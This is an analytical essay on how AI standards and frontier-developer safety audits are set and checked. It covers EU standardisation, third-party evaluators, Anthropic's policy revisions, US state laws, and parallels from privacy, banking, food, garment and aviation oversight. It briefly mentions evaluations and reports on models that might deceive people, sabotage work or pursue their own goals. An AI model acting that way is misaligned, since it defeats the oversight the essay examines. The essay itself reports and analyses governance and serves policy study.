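To save time, CEN and CENELEC decided in October 2025 that certain AI standards could skip the formal vote if the enquiry went well. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls this "exceptional and temporary" and says the enquiry remains open to everyone. But when a standard skips the vote, the committee deals with the enquiry comments only in the next version. A consumer group could point out a weak definition during the enquiry and still see it in the published text. The Commission would then be the only remaining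 check before citation.

Postponing the rules also exempts more products. A company that lawfully starts selling a high-risk system before the rules apply can generally keep selling the same model without meeting them until it significantly changes the design. A hiring program that goes on sale in November 2027 could therefore stay on the market for years without anyone, including its provider, having to check it against the standards.

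## What are developers of the most advanced AI audited against?

JTC 21's standards are for high-risk uses of AI. The companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, do not yet have a settled standard for managing the most severe risks. Each has instead written its own safety framework. The framework describes the severe risks the company tracks, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon, and what the company will do about them. An outside reviewer usually either tests a model on tasks agreed with the developer or checks the company's conduct and reasoning against documents the company wrote.

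### Testing a model and checking a company

Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety group that has done outside reviews, distinguishes "fact generation" from "evidence analysis". The non-profit METR and the UK's AI Security Institute generate facts when they test whether a model has dangerous capabilities. A reviewer who analyses evidence reads what the company has gathered and judges whether it supports the company's conclusions. Shlegeris expects outsiders to generate only a small part of the relevant facts during the riskiest period, and companies to report the rest. Even a sceptical reviewer would then work mostly with evidence the company chose to collect.

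Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) give the fullest account of present practice, up to December 2025, in *Frontier AI Auditing*. Several of them work for organisations that review AI developers and would benefit from more demand for reviews, but their account is unflattering to the reviewers. Evaluators usually work under bespoke, confidential contracts whose terms regulators and the public rarely see. When a review uses non-public information, the developer can substantially influence its timing, its scope and whether its results are published.

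Suppose a developer gives an evaluator one week with a new model before release and asks only about cyberattacks. The evaluator may do excellent work and still lack the time to follow up an odd result or the mandate to ask about biological weapons. If the contract also lets the developer approve the report's text, readers can't tell whether the developer softened or removed a finding.

Most evaluators have no more access than ordinary users. Developers' reports on new models sometimes mention outside evaluators without naming them or explaining their methods. The evaluators focus on what models can do and, increasingly, on whether they tend to deceive people. They pay much less attention to how the company makes safety decisions. Most reviews also cover a system at a single point in time, and companies often update the system without giving the evaluator access to test it again.

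These reviews can still make models safer. Before releases, government institutes in the UK and the US have found problems that the developers then fixed. But developers take part voluntarily, and evaluators depend on their goodwill for access and sometimes for money. Brundage and colleagues show that developers can shape a review, but not how often they do so to hide something. Because the contracts are confidential, outsiders can't work that out either.

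### Who set the scope of two published reviews?

Anthropic has published reports on the risk that its models might sabotage people's work or pursue goals of their own, and METR has reviewed one of these. Brundage and colleagues consider the review one of the first to reach even the lowest of their four proposed levels of assurance. Anthropic chose the subject and wrote the argument, and METR judged it, relying partly on private information. METR could have found the argument weak, so the review did much more than confirm that a document existed. But because the report was about sabotage, the review doesn't show whether Anthropic can prevent people from using its models to make weapons.

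METR chose a different arrangement for its *Frontier Risk Report*, which it wrote itself, combining fact generation with evidence analysis. This gave METR more control over the questions, but METR withheld which company some of the information came from and deliberately made the developers very hard to compare. Shlegeris explains that rankings push companies to improve but also give them more reason to withhold private information from the reviewer. Readers of METR's report can learn about risk across the industry, but not which developer to avoid.

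### A weaker promise is easier to keep

Suppose a developer's safety framework contains ten promises. An outside reviewer finds that the developer kept eight but did not test its models as often as it had promised or protect them from theft by its own staff. The developer then deletes those two promises. The next year, the reviewer finds that it kept all eight that remain. Its compliance has risen from 80% to 100%, although its testing and security have not changed.

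The same measure can make a company look worse for taking on harder promises. If a second company keeps all eight of its promises, then adds two difficult ones and keeps only one of them, its compliance falls from 100% to 90%, even though it is doing more for safety than before.

Anthropic relaxed a rule in its own safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, after slightly missing a deadline. Anthropic (2026) keeps a public record of changes to the policy. In October 2024, the company reported that, under the first version, it had finished one round of tests three days after a three-month deadline. The new version extended the interval to six months. Anthropic explained that the extra days had produced better tests and that a longer interval would avoid rushed ones. That is a sensible reason, but the change also means that a five-month gap between tests, which would have broken the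 old policy, is now allowed.

In May 2025, the month it first activated its "ASL-3" safeguards, Anthropic changed a footnote to the ASL-3 security standard, which is meant to prevent the theft of its more dangerous models. The standard had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the threats it covered, but the new footnote excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. Anthropic called this a minor revision. A reviewer using the new text could pass the company without checking whether a skilled employee could steal a model.

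### Anthropic's pause commitment

Anthropic made a much larger change on 24 February 2026. The 2023 policy required stricter safeguards once a model reached a given level of capability. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic had committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaced that promise with a list of what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors and a list of what it thinks the whole industry should do, which it "cannot commit to following" alone. Anthropic still promises to delay its most capable models if it has either clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, or strong evidence that all the competitors close to having one can make a strong case that they have contained catastrophic risk. Its more detailed safety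 goals are now public targets that it will grade itself on, "not hard commitments".

The main reason it gave was a collective action problem. If one careful developer paused while others continued, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) added three more difficulties:

- Its capability thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high either.
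- Governments had acted slowly, and the political climate had turned against regulation.
- Some of the later safeguards might be impossible for one company. Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which found the highest of its security levels "currently not possible".

Anthropic had left the safeguards for its later levels largely undefined. It acknowledged that it could have defined them so that compliance was easy, but thought this would undermine the spirit of the policy. Doing so would also have been less visible, because the promise to pause would have stayed in the text and a reviewer checking compliance would have found nothing wrong. Anthropic instead changed the promise openly, which at least let critics see the change and object to it.

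Because of the change, a reviewer can now reach a different verdict on the same conduct. Suppose a careless competitor is about to release a very powerful model, and Anthropic develops a similar one without the safeguards it recommends for the industry. Under the old policy, Anthropic would have had to pause or first relax its requirements, which it had reserved the right to do in such a case. Under the new policy, it can go ahead without amending anything if it explains its reasoning in a published Risk Report. If the competitor's behaviour is a major part of the argument, the report also needs approval from Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outsiders that appoints some of its directors. According to Anthropic, no such situation had arisen when it changed the policy.

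Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely believe it broke its commitments. Karnofsky (2026), who led the rewrite, wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on the day Anthropic released the policy that he expected some people to be upset. He pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had specifically warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. But a critic commenting on his post recalled Anthropic employees describing the policy as an explicit commitment that outsiders should hold the company to. Both accounts can be true, and a compliance review could not settle the dispute, because a company that amends its policy by the correct procedure has complied with it.

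### What the new policy lets outsiders check

The new policy is weaker in some respects, but Anthropic must now publish a Risk Report every three to six months, covering its models' capabilities, its safeguards and the overall level of risk. In some circumstances an outside reviewer must see a nearly complete version and publish a commentary. The reviewer can disagree with the report's main claims, recommend ways to reduce the risk, and object to what Anthropic has removed from the public version. The reviewer must protect confidential information but may otherwise publish anything, including complaints about how Anthropic handled the review.

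This review goes beyond checking whether the company kept its promises. But Anthropic decides when the policy requires it. It is compulsory only if Anthropic concludes that a model could dramatically accelerate the work of top research teams and its leaders also judge that the public report omits information a safety researcher would need. In February 2026 none of its models met the test, although the company was already running trial reviews. Anthropic also chooses the reviewers, who must not have a financial interest in the company. Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust has had the power to request a review and to approve the choice of reviewers, which makes it harder for executives to pick a friendly reviewer.

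The policy separately provides for a third party to check about once a year whether Anthropic followed its main procedures. This review will focus on "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". The third party could confirm that Anthropic published a Risk Report on time and sent it to the right people, and never consider whether the risk was acceptable.

A yearly reviewer also needs to know which promises applied on which date. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July and was the fifth version in less than five months. Some of the changes were clarifications, and one, in May, revised the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic keeps the old versions online, so readers can trace the changes, but a statement that the company "complied with its policy" would mean little without a version number.

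### The case for checking promises anyway

In 2025, researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) proposed regular third-party reviews of whether AI developers follow their own safety frameworks. They argued that this is currently hard for outsiders to know. Reviews could lead companies to follow their frameworks more closely, and give staff, directors and the public some assurance that they had. The researchers also listed drawbacks, including leaks of sensitive information, expense and damage to a company's reputation, and described options ranging from minimal to comprehensive reviews.

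The obvious weakness of this kind of review is that a company with a poor framework could pass. But the review doesn't require society to agree first on how much risk is acceptable, which may take years. The company has already made its promises, and it can hardly complain that a standard it wrote is unfair or impractical. If a reviewer can't tell whether the company kept a promise, that is also useful to know, because it means the promise is too vague.

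Anthropic's 2024 self-assessment supports this argument. The company was only checking whether it had followed its own policy, but it discovered that some of its tests lacked basic techniques for getting a model to perform at its best. Without those techniques, a test can make a dangerous model look harmless. Anthropic thought the risk that it had seriously underestimated its models was low, but the flaw weakened the evidence for safety, which made it much more important than a deadline missed by three days.

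Those findings came from a company willing to publish them. An outside reviewer would be more useful at a company that was not, but such a company is also less likely to volunteer. Shlegeris classes GovAI's proposal as a review of evidence about a company's preparedness, based partly on private information. Readers would therefore have to trust the reviewer's account of documents they could not see. But they could read the company's commitments and compare this year's with last year's. A reviewer could help by listing every commitment the company had removed or weakened since the previous review, so that a higher compliance score did not hide these changes.

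### What California requires

Lawmakers have built on these frameworks instead of replacing them. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* compares American state bills with rules elsewhere and finds that a requirement to write and update such a framework appears repeatedly.

California's SB 53 (text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) has applied since January 2026 to developers with annual revenue above $500 million whose models took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train. They must write, publish and follow a framework for "catastrophic risk". The law defines this as a material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident involving weapons, certain autonomous crimes or loss of control. A developer therefore can't exclude biological weapons from its framework, but it sets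 its own safeguards and its own thresholds for deciding when a model is dangerous.

The developer can also change the framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. It may not make materially false or misleading statements about whether it follows the framework, unless they are reasonable and made in good faith. SB 53 therefore lets a developer weaken a promise publicly but makes it risky to break one secretly. The law does not require an audit. A developer must describe how it uses third parties to assess risks and disclose how far they were involved with each new model, but it can choose those third parties itself.

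Anthropic's case is slightly more complicated because it uses a separate compliance framework to meet legal requirements such as California's SB 53. That law may not oblige Anthropic to keep a promise that appears only in its voluntary policy. Anyone who reads that a developer "complied with its safety framework" needs to know which document the reviewer used.

*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on how to put SB 53 into practice, defends the general approach on the grounds that companies have much of the technical expertise and that AI changes so fast that premature rules could entrench bad policy. The law therefore relies on companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, and on government bodies to verify their claims. Several contributors have since moved to organisations with a stake in the law, including Anthropic, OpenAI and California's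 emergency services office, which receives the incident reports.

Verification is the weaker half so far. The state receives summaries of risk assessments and reports of serious incidents, and the law protects whistleblowers. These can reveal a broken promise, but they mostly depend on the company or its staff coming forward. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), by the campaign group ARI, warned that without a robust requirement for third-party verification, the state might enforce the law only in fairly egregious cases. The Carnegie report also concludes that California needs to strengthen its evaluation capacity, and lists how detailed the frameworks should be among the early choices that will shape how the state manages risk. The level of detail matters for audits because an auditor can't find a breach of a promise that doesn't have any.

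AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) similarly argues that transparency is the right place to start, because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. This is a good reason not to write every threshold into a statute, but a less persuasive reason for having nobody outside the company judge whether its thresholds make sense.

### Who will audit developers in Illinois?

New York's law, which applies from January 2027, also requires frameworks but not audits. In July 2026 Illinois became the first state to require an independent audit of these developers. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, explain that the yearly audits begin in January 2028. The auditor must decide whether the developer "substantially complied" with the law, explain each deviation and assess the developer's internal controls.

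The developer picks and pays the auditor. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. The auditor must have experience with experts in frontier model safety, and must get access to everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted documents. The developer can require the auditor to read sensitive material on its premises and can restrict note-taking. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the report to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency.

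These rules do more to make the auditor independent than to make the criteria independent. The law requires the developer to define thresholds for dangerous capabilities but does not set them itself. A developer could choose a threshold so high that no model was likely to reach it, and an auditor could still confirm that the threshold existed and that the developer had applied it correctly. This resembles the DSA audits in which EY used "management's definition".

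An Illinois auditor may have more room to object than that suggests. The law calls for generally accepted auditing standards and best practices. If the auditor takes these to include the accountants' test of suitable criteria, they would have to ask whether the developer's thresholds were relevant, complete and neutral before relying on them. The framework must also describe how the developer incorporates national and international standards and industry best practice, so an auditor could question any thresholds that differed markedly from other developers'. But an auditor who wanted to keep the client could read both provisions narrowly.

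Lawyers are already telling developers how to prepare for audits. Levi and colleagues suggest a trial audit before the first compulsory one. The trial could lead a company to fix a dangerous practice, or to rewrite the promise that the practice broke. Cooley (2026), another law firm, warns that audit reports may become "roadmaps for regulators" and advises companies to review the role of legal privilege. The more an audit report exposes a company to lawsuits, the more reason the company has to make promises it is certain to keep.

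AI companies backed the Illinois bill, which passed the House 110 to 0, according to Governing's *Illinois Moves to Become the First State to Mandate AI Safety Audits* (2026). A careful company might welcome an audit that its careless competitors would fail, so this support does not show that the law is weak. But the companies would probably have found it harder to support a law that set the thresholds for them.

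### Outside evaluators under the EU code

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act. Brundage and colleagues found that the code fully covers misuse, unintended behaviour and information security, while state laws in California and New York cover the first two only partly. Neither the code nor the state laws fully cover harms that arise from people's relationships with AI, such as emotional dependence.

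A developer that signs the code still writes its own framework and decides what level of risk is acceptable, though it must justify its decision to the EU's AI Office. It must also have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate its riskiest models, unless a model is at least as safe as a comparable one that has already gone through the process, or the developer has searched for a qualified evaluator and found none. The developer chooses the evaluator and must explain the choice. The AI Office receives the developer's report on the model, with the evaluators' reports where confidentiality allows, but the public may see only summaries.

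| | Who writes the criteria | Who picks the outside reviewer | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | The law defines catastrophic risk; the developer sets thresholds and safeguards | The developer; no audit required | The framework, changes to it, and summaries of risk assessments |
| New York | As in California | The developer; no audit required | The framework and reports on new models |
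| Illinois | As in California, but an auditor also checks compliance with the law | The developer, which also pays | As in California, plus a summary and redacted copy of the audit |
| EU code | The code lists risks and procedures; the developer decides what risk is acceptable | The developer, if no exception applies | Summaries of the framework and model reports, where needed to assess or reduce risk |

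In all four cases the developer chooses any outside reviewer and decides how much danger is too much. The EU differs most because a public authority receives the developer's reasoning and can challenge it. In Illinois, much depends on how boldly the auditor interprets the law.

California has begun to look for criteria that don't come from the developer. *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, published by Transparency Coalition, a campaign group that advised lawmakers on the bills, describes two measures enacted in 2026. SB 813 has a state agency convene working groups to set standards and procedures for organisations that verify AI companies' claims. AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors and bars unregistered auditors from offering audits. Virginia has ordered a study of licensing. In December 2026, *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in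 major AI companies* (Washenko, 2026) reported on a further proposal, the Assure Act, which would also extend the state's rules to more companies.

A register can exclude unqualified auditors, but it does not limit how dangerous a model is allowed to be. SB 813's working groups could do so by setting thresholds as well as procedures. But they are open to the same pressures as JTC 21, because the people who know most about frontier models tend to work for the companies that build them.

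## What happened in other industries when the audited party set the terms?

Audits of AI are only a few years old, so it is too early to know whether most of the systems that passed should have. The record is longer in online privacy, banking, food, clothing and aviation, where the audited party or its industry has controlled part of a check and investigators or researchers later found what the check had missed.

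Three of these cases are well known because of a scandal or a disaster. They are a poor guide to how often such arrangements fail, because congressional committees report only on the failures. The evidence on banks and food additives is more representative, because researchers examined large numbers of decisions, whether or not anything had gone wrong.

### Facebook changes a control

In 2011 Facebook settled charges by the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) that it had misled users about their privacy. The order, which became final in 2012, required Facebook to run a privacy programme and have an outside assessor report on it every two years. Facebook hired the accounting firm PwC, which judged the company against its own programme, as assessors did in other FTC privacy settlements.

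The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2018), a campaign group, obtained a letter to the FTC that describes how this worked. Management defined the programme with nine "assertions", which are statements about what it achieves, and supported them with 61 controls, which are procedures meant to make those statements true. If Facebook had written no control for a particular risk, PwC had no obvious reason to test for it.

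PwC's April 2017 report on Facebook covered the two years to 11 February 2017. Associated Press' *Audit clears Facebook despite Cambridge Analytica leaks* (2018) quotes the report's opinion that the company's controls had worked effectively "in all material respects". But Nextgov's *FTC's Facebook Audit Didn't Catch Cambridge Analytica Leaks* (2018) says Facebook had discovered in 2015 that the developer of the app "thisisyourdigitallife" had sold data on millions of users to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy.

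The scandal is weaker evidence against the criteria than it looks. The app collected most of the data in 2014, before the period PwC's report covered. An assessor who tests a sample of controls could also miss one dishonest developer under any standard, and Facebook may not have told PwC about the sale.

A less famous episode is better evidence. Facebook had let phone manufacturers build their own versions of its app, which gave them access to users' data. As one of its controls, Facebook asked the manufacturers to confirm that they were complying with its privacy rules. PwC found little evidence that Facebook checked their answers, and warned that the "lack of comprehensive monitoring" made faulty privacy settings harder to detect. Facebook then replaced the control with one that only required manufacturers to agree to its data use policy, according to MLex's *FTC-mandated privacy assessments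 fall short of expectations*. PwC tested the new control in the next two assessments and, Facebook later told Senator Ron Wyden, listed no exceptions.

Facebook was allowed to make this change. PwC had done its job by finding the weakness, and its later reports were presumably accurate about the new control. But the weakness disappeared from the reports without any sign that Facebook had begun to monitor the manufacturers. An AI developer that deletes a difficult promise from its safety framework could improve its compliance score in the same way.

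FTC staff noticed a gap in the scope too. In emails that EPIC also obtained, they complained that PwC's 2015 report did not show "whether and how Facebook addressed the impact of acquisitions" on the programme. Facebook had bought WhatsApp in 2014. According to the letter to the FTC, acquired companies came under the formal programme to the extent that Facebook built their technology into its own services. FTC staff had similar concerns about the 2017 report.

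*Understanding and Improving Privacy “Audits” under FTC Orders* (2018), by the former FTC lawyer Megan Gray, explains that these reports offered so little protection because they were "attestations", in which an accountant gives an opinion on assertions made by management. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, would not call them audits, since it reserves that word for checks against predefined criteria. The campaigner Pam Dixon, quoted by Gizmodo, suggested that FTC staff who called an assessment an audit should stay after work and write out the correction 100 times.

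Gray's most drastic proposal was for the FTC to stop relying on attestations. Failing that, she wanted it to specify in more detail what the assessor must cover, including how data flows through the company and any violations of the order during the period.

The FTC addressed part of this problem in a 2019 order against Facebook, which came with a $5 billion penalty. The assessor must now gather facts, take samples and run tests independently, and may not rely primarily on management's assertions. The FTC can approve or remove the assessor. The order also specifies more of what the privacy programme must contain, though Facebook still designs much of it. In 2023 the FTC said that the new assessor had found several gaps and weaknesses in the programme. This suggests that the new terms produced a more critical report, but the FTC changed the criteria, the evidence and its control over the assessor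 at the same time, so nobody can tell which change mattered most.

### Banks that measure their own risk

A bank has to fund part of its lending with shareholders' money, called capital, so that it can absorb losses when borrowers default. Riskier loans require more capital. Under the traditional approach, regulators decide how risky each type of loan is. Basel II, an international agreement that Germany introduced in 2007, let banks instead use their own models to estimate the probability that a borrower will default within a year. The regulators' formula turns that estimate into a capital requirement.

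The bank supplies the most important number in the Basel II capital formula, the borrower's chance of default, though it cannot change the formula itself. Suppose a bank makes a €100 million corporate loan that runs for two and a half years, and would lose 45% of it if the borrower defaulted. If the bank reports a 2% chance of default, the formula requires about €9.2 million of capital. If it reports 1%, the requirement falls by about a fifth, to about €7.4 million, even though the loan is no safer.

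Unlike most work on audits, research on these models can compare what the audited party reported with what happened. In *The Limits of Model‐Based Regulation*, Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2022) used data on individual German loans. They also had a comparison group because, according to their brief for the Cato Institute, an American think tank, German supervisors approved each bank's models one portfolio at a time. At any moment, a bank had some portfolios under the new approach and others still waiting. A recession or a change in the bank's management would affect both groups.

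Banks reported lower default probabilities for the portfolios that had moved, but more of those borrowers defaulted. In an earlier version of the paper, Behn and colleagues found that the estimates used for regulation were too low by 0.5 to 1 percentage point. A related paper, *Risk weights, lending, and financial stability*, found no such error for loans under the traditional approach, where a low estimate would not have lowered the bank's capital requirement.

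The underreporting was larger at banks that gained more from it, a pattern that honest mistakes should not produce. The banks also charged higher interest rates on loans made under the new approach, which suggests that their lending staff knew these loans were riskier than the models implied. Honest mistakes could still explain some of the underreporting, since the models were new and the financial crisis began soon after the reform.

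Portfolios did not move in random order, so this was not a true experiment. Supervisors approved each model only once they were comfortable that it was reliable. That should have made the approved models better than the ones still waiting, which makes the result more worrying. The study covers only one country and one reform, but it is the best causal evidence in any of the five cases.

Supervisors could easily miss the bias in the models they approved, because a small bias is hard to detect in data from one bank. Suppose a model predicts that 1% of 1,000 borrowers will default, when the true rate is 1.5%. The supervisor expects ten defaults and sees about 15. If the model were right and defaults were independent, 15 or more would still happen about one year in twelve. In practice defaults come in waves, which makes the bias even harder to detect. The researchers could see the pattern because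 they had data from many banks and knew what had happened to the loans.

The international committee that writes the Basel rules responded in 2017 with an "output floor". A bank's capital requirement is based on its total risk-weighted assets. When fully phased in, the floor prevents a bank from using its own models to reduce that total below 72.5% of what the standard approach would give. Suppose a bank has €100 billion of risk-weighted assets under the standard approach and €60 billion under its own models. The floor raises the second figure to €72.5 billion. At a basic requirement of 8%, the bank needs €5.8 billion of capital instead of €4.8 billion. The EU began phasing in the floor in 2025.

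The floor limits how much a bank can gain from a biased model, but it doesn't correct the model. A bank whose models produce €80 billion is above the floor and can keep its full saving, even if the correct figure is €90 billion. The floor also makes a bank whose loans really are very safe hold more capital than those loans require.

### Food companies that choose the experts

Since 1958, American food companies have needed approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before using a new additive, unless qualified experts generally recognise the substance as safe for its intended use. The exception, known as GRAS, was meant for familiar ingredients such as salt. Companies may decide for themselves that a substance qualifies, and they don't have to tell the FDA.

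Congress and the FDA wrote the test, which requires a "reasonable certainty in the minds of competent scientists" that the substance is not harmful, but the company chooses the scientists. *Conflicts of Interest in Approvals of Additives to Food* (Neltner, Alger and colleagues, 2013) examined all 451 notices that companies voluntarily sent to the FDA between 1997 and 2012, and classified whoever had made each safety decision.

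| Who decided that the additive was safe | Notices | Share |
|---|---|---|
| An employee of the manufacturer | 101 | 22.4% |
| An employee of a consulting firm the manufacturer chose | 60 | 13.3% |
| An expert panel chosen by the manufacturer or its consultant | 290 | 64.3% |
| A standing panel chosen by a third party | 0 | 0% |

The panels averaged 3.5 members and often included the same people. Ten individuals held 43% of the seats, and at least one of them sat on 225 of the 290 panels. One person sat on 128. Neltner and colleagues doubted that a shortage of experts explained this, since one professional body had certified 1,200 food scientists. They accepted that an experienced panellist might know the rules better and write a notice that the FDA was less likely to question.

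These figures show that conflicts of interest were nearly universal, but not that they led to bad decisions. Neltner and colleagues acknowledged this, and did not re-examine any additive's safety. Several food safety experts challenged the study, according to NutraIngredients-USA's *Conflicts of interest are ‘ubiquitous’ in GRAS determinations, alleges study*. Three of the study's six researchers worked for The Pew Charitable Trusts, which was campaigning for reform. Ten years later, *Out of balance* (Matouskova, Neltner and Maffini, 2023) reported that the conflicts had persisted.

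The sample probably makes the system look better than it is, because it contains only the decisions that companies were willing to show the FDA. Neltner and colleagues cited an estimate that companies had cleared about 1,000 more substances without notifying the agency. They found one occasion in 16 years when the FDA sought a safety decision it had not received. In 2010, after reports of serious injuries and deaths among young people, it asked four makers of caffeinated alcoholic drinks whether they had determined that the caffeine was safe. None had. One company later submitted a notice, which the FDA found insufficient, and all four appear to have removed the caffeine.

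The FDA's review of voluntary notices is a real check because FDA staff cannot have a financial interest in the outcome. But a company that expects a bad answer can withdraw its notice, which ends the review. The substance often goes on sale anyway (Ronholm and Hansen, 2026, *A Regulatory Mirage*).

Companies' right to clear their own ingredients may change. In March 2025 Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the US health secretary, told the FDA to explore eliminating it, according to his department (HHS, 2025). The proposal the FDA published on 11 August 2026 is milder (FDA, 2026). It would require companies to notify the agency when they conclude that a substance is safe, with some exceptions, but not to wait for approval. The FDA is taking comments until 9 December. If it adopts the rule unchanged, companies will have about 20 months to comply.

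*FDA Proposes Mandatory GRAS Notifications for Ingredients Introduced to U.S. Food Supply* (Henderson, 2026) describes a proposal under which a company that asked the FDA to stop reviewing a notice would no longer have met its duty to notify, which would make withdrawal less attractive. For substances already on sale, a company could at first submit only the name, the intended uses and amounts, and proof that the substance was on the market. The FDA would publish this information without endorsing the company's conclusion, and could demand more later.

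Ronholm and Hansen, of the consumer group Consumer Reports, object that these shorter submissions would contain no safety data. They also think the penalty is too weak. A food would stay on sale even if the company never notified the FDA, and the agency would consider the omission only when deciding which substances to review. The proposal would also let companies keep some non-public safety data confidential. That is hard to reconcile with a test based on general recognition, since scientists cannot generally recognise evidence they have not seen.

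The rule would mostly fix a lack of information. The FDA would learn which substances companies had cleared and could look harder at the doubtful ones, if it had the staff. But companies would still choose who makes the first decision. Even this modest version may not survive, as *Self-GRAS No More*, by the law firm Arnall Golden Gregory, predicts a significant legal challenge. New York is not about to fill the gap with a state law either. In November, the governor vetoed a bill that would have banned three additives and made companies disclose the ingredients they had cleared themselves, according to the Post Journal's *Hochul vetoes food additive, ingredient disclosure bill* (2026).

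### A factory audit that left out the building

Rana Plaza, an eight-storey building in Bangladesh that housed several clothing factories, collapsed on 24 April 2013, killing more than 1,130 people and injuring more than 2,500. Ten months earlier, auditors from the German testing company TÜV Rheinland had inspected one of the factories, Phantom Apparel.

The auditors were there for a social audit, which examines working conditions such as pay, hours and child labour. According to *More for show than safety*, by the legal campaign group the European Center for Constitutional and Human Rights (ECCHR), a member of the Business Social Compliance Initiative (BSCI) had commissioned the audit. BSCI was an association of retailers and brands with a shared code for their suppliers. The factory was the audited party, but its customers' association decided what the auditors would look at. The customers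 had an interest in the result, because a good audit let them keep buying cheaply and tell shoppers that they had checked conditions.

ECCHR and other groups complained to the German government office that hears cases under the OECD's guidelines for multinational companies. TÜV Rheinland said in its defence that nobody had asked it to examine the building's structure. The office agreed that the structure was outside the audit's scope. In *Bangladesh* (2018), TÜV Rheinland presents the decision as ruling out any joint responsibility for the collapse.

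That is a fair defence of the auditor. Someone who knows how to interview workers about overtime may know nothing about concrete, and it would be unreasonable to blame them for not doing an engineer's job. But it makes the audit look worse, because if TÜV Rheinland followed its instructions, then a competent audit under those instructions could cover worker safety and leave out whether the building would collapse.

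ECCHR also disputes that the auditors did even the narrow job properly, alleging that they missed child labour, discrimination against women and forced overtime. It also asks why the report described the building's construction as good quality if the structure was out of scope. A reader could easily have taken that remark for an engineer's opinion. Commenting on an excluded risk without testing it is more misleading than leaving it out, because it gives readers false comfort.

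It is harder to know whether a wider scope would have prevented the deaths. The owner had added floors without proper permission, and an engineer checking the structure might well have noticed them. But when large cracks appeared the day before the collapse, an engineer who saw them warned that the building was unsafe, and factory managers still ordered people back to work. An audit finding would have helped only if somebody had the power to close the building or a reason to stop buying from its factories.

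The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Social audits in the textile industry* argues that this was typical. Clients present important decisions about scope as technical details of audit design, and they generally leave subcontractors out of the audit. Buyers enforce price and delivery dates through their contracts but treat codes of conduct as separate.

After the collapse, brands and trade unions signed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh, which they controlled jointly. It changed the scope and consequences of inspections. Engineers inspected structures, fire safety and wiring, the Accord published their reports, and brands had to stop buying from factories that refused to make repairs. Ordinary social audits changed less. According to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, the German office's 2018 decision called for a dialogue on publishing audit reports and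 on whether factory owners should pay for audits. The office also thought audit firms could already involve workers' representatives more.

### Boeing employees who acted for the regulator

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) does not have enough engineers to check every part of a new airliner, so it authorises some of the manufacturer's employees to check on its behalf whether designs meet its rules. At Boeing, these "authorized representatives" answered to the FAA for that work, but Boeing paid them and controlled their careers.

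In October 2018 and March 2019, two new Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, killing 346 people. In both, a faulty sensor reading set off MCAS, software that automatically pushed the nose down, and the pilots could not regain control. The Transportation Committee of the US House of Representatives investigated for 18 months. Its final report in 2020 gave five main reasons for the crashes, as listed by Fortune (2020):

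- pressure to update the 737 quickly and cheaply
- faulty assumptions about the design and about how pilots would react
- a "culture of concealment" at Boeing
- conflicts of interest in deputising Boeing's employees
- Boeing's influence over senior FAA managers

In criticising delegation, the House Transportation Committee (2020) documented several cases in which authorised representatives did not tell the FAA about possible safety or certification problems. Business Jet Traveler reports that in 2016 one representative raised concerns inside Boeing but did not pass them on to the FAA, and that Boeing did not adequately change the design.

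Boeing also influenced what the FAA thought it was checking. The committee concluded that Boeing had failed to classify MCAS as a safety-critical system and had played down its novelty. According to the report, as quoted by Good Morning America, Boeing did this to avoid closer scrutiny and extra pilot training. A regulator that must choose which systems to examine closely will naturally look less hard at one the manufacturer describes as a minor change.

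One of the flawed criteria came from the regulator, not from Boeing. Federal guidelines assumed that a pilot would respond within four seconds if MCAS switched on by itself. In a simulator, one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds and had described the result as "catastrophic". This gave Boeing evidence that the four-second figure was wrong in this case, but the committee found that no rule required the company to share it.

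The documents are good evidence that information did not reach the FAA, but weaker evidence that delegation caused the crashes, because the committee also blamed four other factors and had no 737 MAX certified without delegation for comparison. FAA engineers working alone might have missed the problem too. The report was also the work of the committee's Democratic staff. Stephen Dickson, who then ran the FAA, had told Congress that the certification system was not broken. AirlineGeeks' *U.S. House Condemns Boeing, FAA in 737 MAX Disasters* reports that the agency welcomed the scrutiny but maintained that its processes had "consistently produced safe aircraft designs". Air travel did become very safe during decades of delegation.

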